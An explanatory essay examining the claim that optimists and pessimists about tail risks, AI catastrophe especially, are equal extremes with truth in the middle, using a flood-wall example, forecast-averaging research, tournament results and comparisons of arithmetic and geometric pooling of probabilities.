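# Treating optimists and pessimists as equal extremes, and what it does to reasoning about tail risks

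## What the framing claims, and the ideas needed to judge it

In debates about unlikely but very large harms, writers and officials often describe the people who expect the harm and the people who dismiss it as opposite extremes, equally far from the truth, and conclude that the truth lies between them. This symmetric-extremes framing has appeared in arguments over climate change, population growth, Covid-19 and artificial intelligence (AI). Here, optimists are people who think a given large harm is very unlikely, and pessimists are people who think it is likely enough to require costly action. The words don't refer to temperament, and a pessimist may well think the harm will probably not happen.

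A newsletter piece from the business news site Quartz is a clear and fairly careful example of this framing. Its writer contrasts two dominant stories about AI. In one, venture capitalists such as Marc Andreessen publish manifestos promising that technology will liberate the human soul. In the other, respected researchers sign open letters warning of extinction. The writer thinks both camps are certain of themselves and drown out the researchers who expect something more ordinary. Among those researchers are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who argue that AI is a "normal" technology and will spread over decades, as electricity did. The writer recommends "the boring middle", which justifies only careful and deliberate work.

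The same writer points out that regulators stress-test banks for crises that may never come, and that cities adopt earthquake codes decades before any earthquake. "Planning for normal doesn't mean ignoring tail risks", the writer says. A tail risk is the chance of an unlikely but very harmful outcome, far from the expected one. This position is easier to defend than the slogan about the middle, but it leaves open how much planning tail risks deserve, and being in the middle can't settle that.

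Wolde (2026), in *The Core Paradox of AI Discourse*, describes the same division in stronger terms, with "hype-driven optimists" at one extreme and "doomsday pessimists" at the other, each pushing a partly correct view until it becomes distorted. Wolde denies wanting a weak compromise and recommends pragmatism, which means asking what a system does, under what conditions it fails and which safeguards exist. These are good questions, but pragmatism is a method, and someone who applied it honestly could end up at either extreme.

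### Four steps

Suppose a river town must decide whether to build a flood wall. Some residents point out that the streets haven't flooded in a century, put the chance of a disastrous flood in the next fifty years at 1 percent, and want no wall. Others point to heavier rain and new building upstream, put the chance at 20 percent, and want a four-metre wall. The editor of the local paper writes that both groups are being irrational, that the truth is somewhere in the middle, and that the town should build a two-metre wall.

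The editor has taken four steps:

1. Sort the views into two camps.
2. Call the camps equally far out.
3. Infer that the truth lies between them.
4. Infer that the right policy lies between their policies.

Sorting people into two camps already loses information, because it ties a forecast to a policy, and often to a tone of voice, when people combine these in many ways. A real town would also contain an engineer who gives the flood a 20 percent chance but expects any wall to fail, and would rather move the school uphill. It would also contain a shopkeeper who gives the flood a 1 percent chance but would pay for the wall anyway.

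The AI case has the same problem. The best-known extinction letter, as Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* recounts, was a single sentence from the Center for AI Safety in 2023. The signatories ask that reducing the risk of extinction from AI be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They give no probability, so someone who thought extinction quite unlikely could sign. The chief executives of all three leading AI labs signed, according to *AI 14 A Very Good Sentence*, a newsletter issue from that week. One of them was Sam Altman of OpenAI. The Quartz writer cites his talk of graduates taking jobs on spaceships by 2035 as an example of the utopian vision. Altman therefore belongs to both camps, and the letter does not express the certainty that the writer finds in both.

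The second step, equal distance, needs a fixed point to measure from. If that point is the truth (for a probability, the figure that the evidence best supports), the editor is arguing in a circle. On a number line, two different estimates are equally far from the truth only when the truth is exactly halfway between them. If the estimates are a and b and the true value is t, then |a − t| = |b − t| with a ≠ b implies t = (a + b)/2. The editor therefore can't know that the estimates are equally far off without already knowing the conclusion, that the truth is halfway between them. More often the fixed point is common opinion, or what sounds reasonable. An editor can judge distance from that well enough, but that distance depends on what the townspeople think and is little evidence about the river.

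The truth lies between two camps' estimates only if one is too high and the other too low, which is called bracketing. This is common, but both estimates can also be too high or both too low. If the gauge records upstream support a figure of 30 percent, then both groups in the town have estimated too low, the pessimists are closer, and any number between the two estimates is less accurate than the pessimists' own.

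The last step fails most easily, because a policy depends on costs as well as probabilities. Suppose everyone comes to agree on 8 percent, and the flood they fear would crest at three and a half metres. Either building the four-metre wall or building nothing may be the better choice, depending on what the wall costs and what the town stands to lose. The compromise, a two-metre wall, would cost a good deal and fail to protect the town from that flood, so it is the hardest of the three options to defend unless smaller floods also matter.

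### Three things called "the middle"

Part of the framing's appeal comes from using "middle" to describe estimates, outcomes and policies. A middle estimate is a number or probability between the two sides' figures, such as 8 percent for the disastrous flood. A middle outcome is a future that is neither very good nor very bad, such as the river coming into the lower streets, ruining some carpets and going down again. A middle policy is a course of action between the two sides' recommendations, such as the two-metre wall.

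A person can hold one of these without holding the others. A resident can accept the middle estimate of 8 percent and still expect no flood, since that is by far the most likely outcome. Another can agree entirely with the pessimists about the river but support the two-metre wall because the council won't vote for anything higher. A resident who is sure that nothing worse than wet carpets will happen puts the chance of disaster close to zero, as the optimists do, rather than at the middle estimate.

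In the Quartz piece, "the boring middle" is partly an outcome, gradual change like that brought by electricity, and partly a policy of patient regulation. The writer doesn't estimate the probability of disaster. Wolde's middle also combines an outcome, in which AI is neither uniformly liberating nor uniformly destructive, with a policy of conditional safeguards. Two readers could agree with everything in either piece and still give probabilities of catastrophe that differ by a factor of twenty.

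### Probability, odds and expected loss

A probability is a number from 0 to 1, or from 0 to 100 percent, that measures how likely something is. When an event has no long record, its probability reflects how strongly the available evidence supports expecting it. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 20 percent gives odds of 0.20/0.80, or 1 to 4, and a probability of 1 percent gives odds of 1 to 99. Small probabilities are almost equal to their odds, but near certainty the two differ greatly. A probability of 99 percent gives odds of 99 to 1, and 99.9 percent gives odds of 999 to 1. The choice of scale matters when someone looks for the midpoint between two forecasts.

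A probability distribution gives the probability of each possible outcome, and its tail is the outcomes far from the expected one. As outcomes get more extreme, their probability falls slowly in a fat tail, but in a thin tail it falls so fast that they soon hardly matter.

Expected loss is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose the town hires two hydrologists, and each estimates the probabilities of three sizes of flood, at most one of which will happen in the next fifty years.

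| Damage (millions of dollars) | Thin tail: probability | Thin tail: contribution (millions) | Fat tail: probability | Fat tail: contribution (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1 | 10% | 1 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 2% | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.00001% | 0.0001 | 0.4% | 4 |
| **Expected loss** | | **about 1.1** | | **7** |

Both hydrologists think a dry future is most likely, with the first putting its probability at 89.9 percent and the second at 87.6 percent, and both give the ordinary bad flood 10 percent. Yet a wall that cost $3 million and stopped all three floods would be worth buying on the second hydrologist's figures but not on the first's. More than half of the second hydrologist's expected loss comes from an event with a probability of 0.4 percent. A town that cannot recover from a billion-dollar loss might reasonably pay more than $7 million to remove the risk.

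Expected loss is the average loss over all possible outcomes, not the loss in an average outcome. A climate adaptation textbook from BCcampus, a Canadian publisher of open textbooks, warns that planners who build their models on the "middle of the distribution" may treat the extremes as too unlikely to matter, even though their probabilities are not trivial when the distribution has a fat tail.

The economist Martin Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, described the tail as a race between falling probabilities and rising damages. The table shows both results. In the fat-tailed figures, each tenfold increase in damage cuts the probability only fivefold, so each larger flood adds twice as much to the expected loss as the one before. If the probability fell twentyfold each time, the contributions would halve, from 1 million to 500,000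 to 250,000, and the worst floods would matter less and less. To make their case, pessimists therefore have to show that the probabilities fall slowly, as well as that the outcome would be frightening. That is hard to show for an event without precedent, and it is equally hard for optimists to show that the probabilities fall fast. Weitzman thought that deep uncertainty about what might go wrong, combined with damages that have no clear upper limit, would itself tend to produce fat tails.

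### Aristotle, Mill and Goethe on the middle

Aristotle is often thought to support people who trust the middle, but the mean he describes in *Nicomachean Ethics* is not the midpoint. He places each virtue between two vices, as courage lies between cowardice and rashness. But if ten pounds of food are too much for a man and two pounds too little, a trainer will not necessarily order six, which would be too little for the wrestler Milo and too much for a beginner. Some acts, such as theft and murder, have no mean because any amount is wrong.

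The two vices also don't have to be equally far from the virtue. Cowardice is further from courage than rashness is, and Aristotle advises anyone aiming at the mean to steer away from the worse extreme first, because "of the extremes one is more erroneous, one less so". He also noticed that the coward calls the brave man rash while the rash man calls him a coward, so a charge of extremism depends partly on where the accuser stands. All this is about feelings and conduct, and Aristotle gives no rule here for estimating how high a river will rise. For that purpose, his example of the trainer, who looks at the particular athlete before prescribing food, is more useful.

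John Stuart Mill is a better authority for the framing. In *On Liberty* (1859), he considers the case where the received opinion is false and the case where it is true, then describes a third that he thinks is more common than either, in which conflicting doctrines "share the truth between them". He says popular opinion usually holds one part of the truth and dissenters another, and each side mistakes its part for the whole. If he is right, a listener who dismisses either camp in the flood debate will probably miss part of the truth.

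Two sides can share the truth without having equal shares of it. Mill's example is Rousseau, whose attack on civilisation came as a "salutary shock" to an age in love with its own progress. Mill thought the age was nearer the truth than Rousseau, with much less error in its views, but that Rousseau had exactly the truths it lacked. The remedy was to add those truths to what people already believed. Splitting the difference would have given up some of what Rousseau's opponents had right. In the town, the optimists may be right that disastrous floods are rare on this river, and the pessimists may be right that new building upstream has made the old records a poor guide. The council can accept both claims in full and use hydrology to work out the probability of a flood. Mill's own list of opposites that need each other (property and equality, liberty and discipline) consists of goods that a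 society has to balance, whereas in a dispute over a forecast one side can simply be wrong.

Goethe was blunter. In a late maxim, he says that the problem lies between two opposed opinions, and he rejects the common claim that the truth lies there. A milder version, in the English translation of his *Maxims and Reflections*, says that when two masters of the same art disagree, "the insoluble problem lies midway between them". On this view, a dispute between competent people shows what needs investigating. For the town, that might mean sending a surveyor upstream before anyone picks a number.

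### The argument to moderation

Logic texts use the names "argument to moderation" and "false compromise" for the inference that the truth is in the middle because two views are opposed. Palomar College's *False Compromise*, a page for students of logic, describes the error as settling on a middle position without considering the arguments for or against either side. Its best example comes from August 2019, when the National Hurricane Center had warned that Hurricane Dorian could make landfall anywhere between Miami and Charleston. Someone on National Public Radio asked whether this meant the storm would probably hit Jacksonville, roughly halfway between the two. The Center's spokesman quickly corrected the mistake. The wide range meant that forecasters did not know where the storm would land, and it put Jacksonville in no extra danger.

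William Hazlitt mocked the appeal to the middle ground before the textbooks covered it. His *On common-place critics* (1816) lists the opinions of a man who has none of his own, including that "truth lies in the middle, between the extremes of right and wrong". The joke works because one of those extremes is right, so any move away from it is towards error.

In a political variant, people treat criticism from both sides as evidence of merit. The dictionary of argumentation at the French research laboratory ICAR gives the example of a speaker who argues that a policy must be good because both the far right and the far left attack it. But a bad policy can also draw criticism from both sides. The same entry uses the judgment of Solomon, the biblical king who proposed cutting a disputed baby in half, to illustrate that some disputed things cannot be divided.

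The middle position may still be true. A fallacious argument is one whose premises do not support its conclusion, but there may be other grounds for that conclusion. If a hydrologist studies the gauge records and arrives at 8 percent, a figure between those of the town's two camps, the town should take it seriously because of the records. A resident who rejected it as a mere compromise would be making the editor's mistake in reverse, by judging the number by its position.

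Compromise is also a good way for people who must live together to make decisions. Palomar College acknowledges that laws often pass because each side gives something up, and that an imperfect law may be better than none. A council that builds a two-metre flood barrier because it could not agree on four metres may have made a sensible bargain, but bargaining gave it no information about the river.

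The charge of fallacy is also weaker when the listener has very little information. A newcomer who hears estimates from two strangers and cannot check either still has to believe something, and averaging the two is often a sound way to reduce error.

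## When the midpoint of two estimates is the better guess

Suppose a newcomer to the river town wants to know what a bad flood would cost. One stranger says $40 million, another says $90 million, and nothing suggests which of them knows more. The newcomer will probably settle on the average, $65 million, which is a better method than it looks.

If the true cost is $60 million, the two estimates miss by $20 million and $30 million, but their average misses by $5 million. The estimates fell on opposite sides of the truth, so their errors mostly cancelled. In *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, Larrick and Soll (2006) named this bracketing and pointed out that if it happens even once in a series of estimates by two judges, averaging their estimates must do better over the whole series than the average judge does. This holds for any way of scoring errors in which each extra million of error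 adds at least as much to the penalty as the one before.

If the true cost is $100 million, both strangers' estimates are too low, the first by $60 million and the second by $10 million. Their average misses by $35 million, which is far worse than the second stranger's estimate. But the newcomer didn't know which stranger to believe, and picking one by coin toss would also have missed by $35 million on average. So averaging did as well as a coin toss in this case, and much better in the first case.

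This is the best argument for the midpoint. The newcomer only has to admit that they can't tell which estimate is better, and doesn't have to believe that the truth is in the middle. The newspaper editor who wanted a two-metre wall did believe this, and inferred it from the fact that there were two camps.

### Why disagreement helps

An identity in algebra shows where the gain comes from. For two estimates a and b and a true value t:

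((a + b)/2 − t)² = ((a − t)² + (b − t)²)/2 − ((a − b)/2)²

The left side is the squared error of the average. The right side is the average of the two squared errors, minus the spread of the estimates, which here is the square of half the distance between them. Half the distance between 40 and 90 is 25, so the spread is 625 in both cases. In the first case, the squared errors are 400 and 900, which average 650. Subtracting 625 leaves 25, the square of the midpoint's error of 5. In the second case, the squared errors are 3,600 and 100, which average 1,850. Subtracting 625 leaves 1,225, the square of the midpoint's error of 35.

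For a given average squared error, the further apart two estimates are, the more accurate their average is. If the estimates are identical, averaging them gains nothing. So if two camps give wildly different figures, but each is about as reliable as it would have been had they agreed, the disagreement makes their average more useful and is not a reason to ignore both.

The identity compares the midpoint with the average judge, but the better judge may still be closer to the truth than the midpoint. Suppose the flood would really cost $50 million. The estimates of 40 and 90 bracket the truth and miss by 10 and 40, while the midpoint misses by 15. The midpoint beats the better estimate only when the two estimates bracket the truth and the larger error, E, is less than three times the smaller error, e, since the midpoint of two bracketing estimates misses by (E − e)/2.

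### When averaging works

Yaniv et al. (2012) treat an estimate as the truth plus a random error plus a constant bias, which is a consistent tendency to guess too high or too low. Averaging shrinks the random error. If two judges make independent random errors of the same typical size, their average has a typical random error about 71 percent as large (1 divided by the square root of 2). Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the judges share, however many judges there are. If everyone in the town learned about floods from the same mild century of records, averaging their estimates will reduce the random error but will not correct their shared underestimate of the risk.

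Shared bias also makes bracketing rarer. Two independent judges who are each as likely to guess high as low will bracket the truth half the time. If each has a 90 percent chance of guessing too low, they will bracket it only 18 percent of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1).

When two judges are unbiased and their errors are independent, the plain average of their estimates beats the better judge in the long run unless the other's typical error is more than about 1.7 times as large. If the better judge's errors have a variance of 1 and the other's have a variance of k², the average has a variance of (1 + k²)/4, which is below 1 as long as k is less than the square root of 3. For larger k, the average gives the weaker judge's estimate too much weight to be the better guess.

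The quantity also needs a scale on which halfway is meaningful. Metres of water work, as do dollars if the estimates are fairly close together. But the average of $1 million and $1 billion is about $500 million, which almost ignores the lower estimate, whereas the midpoint by ratio (the geometric mean) is about $32 million. Probabilities have this problem in an awkward form. The midpoint is also sometimes a poor guess because being close is no use. A searcher who hears that a missing hiker is in either the north valley or the south valley should not spend the day on the ridge between them.

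Lastly, the estimates should not have been selected for being extreme. If the local paper asks twenty residents and prints only the highest and lowest figures, the midpoint depends on the two people most likely to have made large errors. The median of all twenty, the figure with half the answers on each side, would be a safer guide.

Public debates break several of these conditions, but in one respect they may suit averaging better than two strangers do. Optimists who want no wall have a reason to shade their figures down, and pessimists who want one have a reason to shade theirs up. When opponents exaggerate in opposite directions, the truth falls between their estimates more often than it would if they erred independently. A listener who suspects both sides of exaggerating, and has no idea which exaggerates more, is therefore right to look somewhere between them. This is probably what many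 people mean when they say the truth is in the middle. The reasoning fails when the camps exaggerate by very different amounts, or when both start from the same bad data.

### Choosing a side

In experiments across a range of tasks, Larrick and Soll found that many people wrongly believe the average of two judges' estimates is no more accurate than the average judge. The mistake is easy to make because the belief is true whenever both judges err on the same side of the true value.

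Soll and Larrick (2009) then studied what people do when they have made a numerical estimate and learn someone else's. People mostly either averaged the two figures or chose one. To compare these strategies, Soll and Larrick built the PAR model, named after its three ingredients: the probability of detecting the more accurate judge, the difference in accuracy between the judges, and the redundancy of their estimates, meaning how seldom they fall on opposite sides of the truth. Averaging was the more effective strategy across a wide range of ordinary conditions. People still tended to prefer choosing, though most participants would have been more accurate if they had always averaged.

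The two flood cases show why it is hard to do well by choosing one of the two estimates. The table covers a long hypothetical series of questions, some like the first case (errors of 20 and 30 on opposite sides) and the rest like the second (errors of 60 and 10 on the same side). It gives the average error from always taking the midpoint, and how often someone choosing one estimate would have to pick the better one to match that average.

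| Share of questions with bracketing | Average error of the midpoint | How often a chooser must be right to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35 | 50% |
| 25% | 27.5 | 62.5% |
| 50% | 20 | 83% |
| 62.5% | 16.25 | 100% |

If the truth never falls between the two estimates, a listener with any skill at telling which judge is better will do better by choosing one than by taking the midpoint. If the truth falls between them on half the questions, the listener has to pick the better judge five times in six, and few people can do that in a field they don't know. If it falls between them on 62.5 percent of questions, even someone who always picks the better judge only ties with the midpoint.

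So a writer who urges readers to take both camps seriously is working against a real tendency to stick with one's own estimate. Minson et al. (2011) cite Soll and Larrick's experiments, along with research on how people take advice, as evidence against the easy assumption that two heads are better than one. Hearing a second opinion does little good if the listener sticks with the first. In the town, an optimist and a pessimist who have just heard each other's estimates would usually do better if each moved some way towards the other's.

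### Two groups that erred in the same direction

Whether the midpoint is the better guess depends on how often the two camps' estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth. Some evidence comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were domain experts, and others were superforecasters, generalists with proven records of accurate prediction. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run. Participants had four months and incentives to share their best arguments, yet neither group changed the other's views much. These were unusually careful opponents, though how far people with the same information should defer to each other is a separate problem.

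By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, compared those answers with the forecasts. Four of the questions were about AI. Three concerned scores on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the fourth concerned winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students. AI systems reached gold level in July 2025.

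| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold level at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups expected slower progress than there was, and the superforecasters were further off every time. The midpoint of their Olympiad forecasts is about 5.5 percent, which is less accurate than the experts' 8.6 percent. A forecast of 8.6 percent isn't refuted when the event happens. The four questions also depend on one underlying trend, so the results are closer to one surprise than four. Still, if both groups had been well calibrated about AI, it would be odd for all four results to be ones that both thought unlikely.

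The climate questions are clearer examples because their answers are plain quantities. Superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The midpoint, $4.00, misses by $3.50, which is the average of the two groups' errors, as in the second flood case. For machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, the forecasts were 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes a year, and the actual figure was 0.01. The midpoint misses by 0.45 million tonnes, again the average of the two errors.

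The experts were further from the truth on these questions, and both groups expected technology to move faster than it did. Someone who decided after the AI results to trust experts and expect rapid change would have done badly on hydrogen. This favours averaging, since it is hard to know in advance which group will be more accurate. It also shows that two groups with different backgrounds and lasting disagreements about the end of the world can still err in the same direction.

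The tournament also supports pooling many participants' forecasts. Taking the median improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over the typical individual, while the gap between the most and least accurate groups was only 0.18 standard deviations and not statistically significant. A reader therefore had much more to gain from pooling forecasts than from finding the right group to follow. But the hydrogen forecasts of $4.50 and $3.50 were already medians. Pooling had removed much of the individual noise and left the shared bias, as we would expect from Yaniv and colleagues' breakdown of errors. A simple extrapolation of the existing trend did at least as well as the pooled forecasts, so looking for information outside both camps can be better than averaging their forecasts.

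None of this shows that the pessimists are right about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so being less surprised by a mathematics medal is weak evidence about whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

A later comparison did find bracketing, with the truth between the forecasts of AI company leaders and those of nearly everyone else, but near the leaders' end. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated the pace most, and AI experts had underestimated it by less. For the most part, only the company leaders had overestimated it, and only a little. Todd reckons that a reader who expected what the leaders promised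 within six months to take six to eighteen months would have done pretty well. If the superforecasters' error was more than three times the leaders', the midpoint between the two groups was less accurate than the leaders' forecasts. A listener would still have had good reasons to discount those forecasts beforehand, since the leaders were selling the product.

### The pace of *AI 2027*

People in one of the camps are running a closely watched test of whether reality has fallen between them. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI comes to automate AI research and soon surpasses human ability. It is near the fast end of the debate, far from the decades of gradual change that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Kokotajlo and his colleagues filled the scenario with predictions they could check later, and they have been checking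 them.

Early in 2026 the AI Futures Project, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), put progress on the measurable predictions at roughly 65 percent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, something the scenario placed a year ahead would take about eighteen months. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had raised the figure to between 70 and 90 percent. They also noted that China had not merged its AI projects under state direction, that the leading American companies had weaker security than the scenario predicted, and that a survey of how much the public cared about AI had barely moved. But the companies' revenue was ahead of the scenario, one of the graders wrote in a comment on Second Thoughts, a site that had discussed the first tally.

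These figures fit the case for the midpoint fairly well. The slow camp never stated its view as a percentage of the scenario's pace, but suppose it expected 25 percent. The midpoint between that and the scenario's 100 percent would be 62.5 percent, very close to the first tally. In August, the midpoint would also have been closer than either camp's estimate if the true figure was 70 percent, but the scenario would have been closest if it was 90 percent.

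In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration was due to AI. METR had been given unusual access to the company to measure how much AI was speeding up its research. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. If METR is right, that speed-up came five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Less than three months before, their most aggressive model forecast had given a speed-up that large less than a 4 percent chance.

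On this measure, progress was faster than the scenario predicted, so averaging the scenario with any slower forecast would have given a less accurate estimate than the scenario alone. Lifland's own forecasts show how quickly the evidence changed. In August he was glad he hadn't adopted an earlier model's forecast of a superhuman coder in late 2028, because his own guess of 2030 looked more accurate. By November he and his co-authors all thought that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slowed down.

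The fast camp was also less extreme than the scenario's title suggests. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median forecasts were somewhat later. Anyone who calculated a midpoint using 2027 as the fast camp's estimate was therefore using a date earlier than the camp's own median.

The November comparison is less secure than the earlier tallies in some respects. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times the historical rate, and a figure near the bottom of that range could put events behind the scenario again. The comparison also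 covers one quantity at one company, whereas the August tally combined several measures. Reality may well be behind *AI 2027* on Chinese policy and ahead of it on research speed, in which case the midpoint could be a good guess for only one of them.

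## What lies halfway between two probabilities

Saying that the probability of a disaster lies halfway between two small forecasts doesn't specify a number, because there is more than one way to calculate a midpoint, such as the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean, and one result can be several times the other. Two forecasts of a rate of progress have a more obvious midpoint, though it may be inaccurate.

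*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute followed up its 2022 tournament by having 11 pessimists about AI and 11 optimists work together for eight weeks. Everyone forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either human extinction or a collapse so deep that the world's population or output stayed tiny for at least a million years. The median pessimist's forecast fell from 25 percent to 20 percent, and the median optimist's rose from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent.

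Participants made these forecasts in spring 2023, so the figures are more useful for arithmetic than as a guide to current opinion. The questions in newer surveys are slightly different. In the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, from February 2026, 59 people attending a summit for leaders in AI safety gave a median of 25 percent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Most people who attend such a summit already think the risk is serious. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a broader panel of AI experts how likely AI was to kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, a much lower threshold than existential catastrophe. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives medians of 2 percent if AI progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid.

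### Two midpoints

The arithmetic mean of the pessimists' 20 percent and the optimists' 0.12 percent is 10.06 percent. Another midpoint is the geometric mean of the odds, which is the square root of their product. The pessimists' odds are 1 to 4 and the optimists' are about 1 to 832, so the geometric mean is about 1 to 58, or a probability of 1.7 percent.

Both figures are halfway between the forecasts, but on different scales. The first, 10.06 percent, is the same number of percentage points from each forecast, and the second, 1.7 percent, differs from each by the same factor in odds, about 14. People who think in ratios will feel that 10.06 percent strongly favors the pessimists, because it is half the pessimists' figure and 84 times the optimists'. People who think in percentage points will feel that 1.7 percent strongly favors the optimists, because it is much closer to their figure.

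The choice of average hardly matters for ordinary probabilities. The same participants also estimated the probability of a wider set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and a severe fall in well-being. The pessimists' median was 40 percent and the optimists' was 30 percent. The arithmetic mean of those figures is 35 percent, and the geometric mean of the odds gives 34.8 percent.

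Taking the geometric mean of the odds ensures that the probabilities of catastrophe and no catastrophe add up to 100 percent. Taking the geometric mean of the probabilities themselves may seem simpler, but it gives 1.5 percent for catastrophe and 89.4 percent for no catastrophe, leaving about 9 percent unaccounted for.

### Two models or two readings

Suppose one of two firms built a bridge, and nobody knows which. Within a century, 20 percent of the first firm's bridges collapse, and 0.12 percent of the second firm's do. If each firm is equally likely to have built this one, the probability of a collapse is 10.06 percent. Out of 10,000 such bridges, half from each firm, about 1,006 would collapse. Someone using the midpoint in log-odds, about 1.7 percent, would expect only about 170.

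A listener is in this position when the two sides have different models of the world, one model is right, and the listener can't tell which. The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* recommends the arithmetic mean to someone who hears 10 percent from one expert and 1 percent from another and doesn't know which to trust. That gives 5.5 percent, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2 percent. (Averaging log odds, the logarithms of the odds, is the same as taking their geometric mean.)

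Now suppose two engineers inspect the same bridge and read the same reports. Evidence multiplies odds. If a certain crack is ten times as common in bridges that later collapse as in bridges that don't, finding it raises the odds of collapse tenfold. An engineer who misreads the evidence will therefore tend to get the odds wrong by some factor. If one engineer's odds are 14 times the correct odds and the other's are one-fourteenth of them, the geometric mean of their odds is correct, but the arithmetic mean of their probabilities can be far too high.

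Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, survey the main ways of combining probabilities. They defend the arithmetic mean, with equal or unequal weights, as a fair way to represent a group's opinions, but not as a way to get closer to the truth. The main formal argument for it is a theorem that, when there are more than two possible states of the world, such averages are the only methods that meet two conditions: the group's probability for an event depends only on the members' probabilities for that event, and an opinion that everyone shares becomes the group's opinion. For people who interpret the same information differently, Dietrich and List prefer geometric pooling. With equal weights and only two outcomes, catastrophe or no catastrophe, geometric pooling amounts to taking the geometric mean of the odds.

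One of their reasons is that the arithmetic mean can depend on whether forecasts are averaged before or after people update on news. Suppose both AI groups learn something that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. If each group updates first, the pessimists go to 71 percent and the optimists to 1.2 percent, and the mean is 36 percent. If a listener averages the original forecasts and then updates, the result is 53 percent. Geometric pooling gives 15 percent in either order.

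This objection has less force against someone who averages because they don't know whose model to trust. The news should also change how much they trust each model, because the pessimists' model gave it a higher probability. The weight on that model rises from 50 to 73 percent, and the weighted average of the updated forecasts is then 53 percent, the same as averaging first and then updating. The error comes from going back to equal weights after seeing evidence that favours one side.

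Ideally, a listener treats other people's probabilities as evidence and updates on them. In *Support for Geometric Pooling*, Baccelli and Stewart found conditions under which geometric pooling gives the same result, but they describe these conditions as restrictive. One is that everyone starts from the same initial probabilities.

The two AI groups apparently reasoned from different starting points. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the optimists tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The pessimists started from the extinctions that have often followed the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, and they gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, but they still hardly converged. Their odds differ by a factor of 208, which seems too large to be noise when each figure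 is the median of 11 people who had read and argued for weeks.

So the dispute looks more like the bridge with two possible builders, which favours averaging the probabilities, but the analogy gives no reason to weight them equally. It is also imperfect, because a thoughtful pessimist who says 20 percent has probably already allowed for some chance that the optimists are right.

Tests on questions with known answers have been more favourable to odds. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model*, compared several methods and got more accurate results from a version of the geometric mean of odds that moves the answer away from 50 percent. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, explain why this adjustment helps. Forecasters who each know part of the evidence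 are rightly cautious, and someone who had all of it could be more confident. Random error also tends to move forecasts near 0 or 100 percent towards the middle, since there is little room for error in the other direction. These are good reasons to use odds for questions about next year's elections, but weaker ones for an event without precedent, where nobody can check whether 1.7 percent or 10 percent was the better forecast.

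### The two groups are not mirror images

The optimists put the probability of catastrophe at 0.12 percent, or odds of 832 to 1 against. Their opposite on the odds scale would be a group that put it at 99.88 percent, or 832 to 1 in favour. The pessimists gave odds of 4 to 1 against, so they also thought a catastrophe was unlikely, but disagreed with the optimists about how unlikely. Even the highest answer in the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* was 95 percent, or only 19 to 1 in favour.

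The difference also affects how much we could learn from the outcome about who was right. The optimists give a 99.88 percent probability to there being no catastrophe by 2100, and the pessimists give it 80 percent, so that outcome would favour the optimists by a ratio of only 1.25 to 1. A catastrophe would favour the pessimists by 167 to 1, but few people would be left to use that evidence.

A view can therefore matter a good deal even to someone who thinks it is probably wrong. Suppose a listener has 90 percent confidence in the optimists' model and 10 percent in the pessimists'. Averaging with those weights gives 0.9 × 0.12 + 0.1 × 20, or about 2.1 percent, which is nearly 18 times the optimists' probability. The proportional effect is much smaller in the other direction. A pessimist who gives the optimists' model a 10 percent weight goes only from 20 to about 18 percent.

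| Weight on the pessimists' view | Weighted average of probabilities | Weighted geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.32% | 0.13% |
| 10% | 2.1% | 0.20% |
| 50% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
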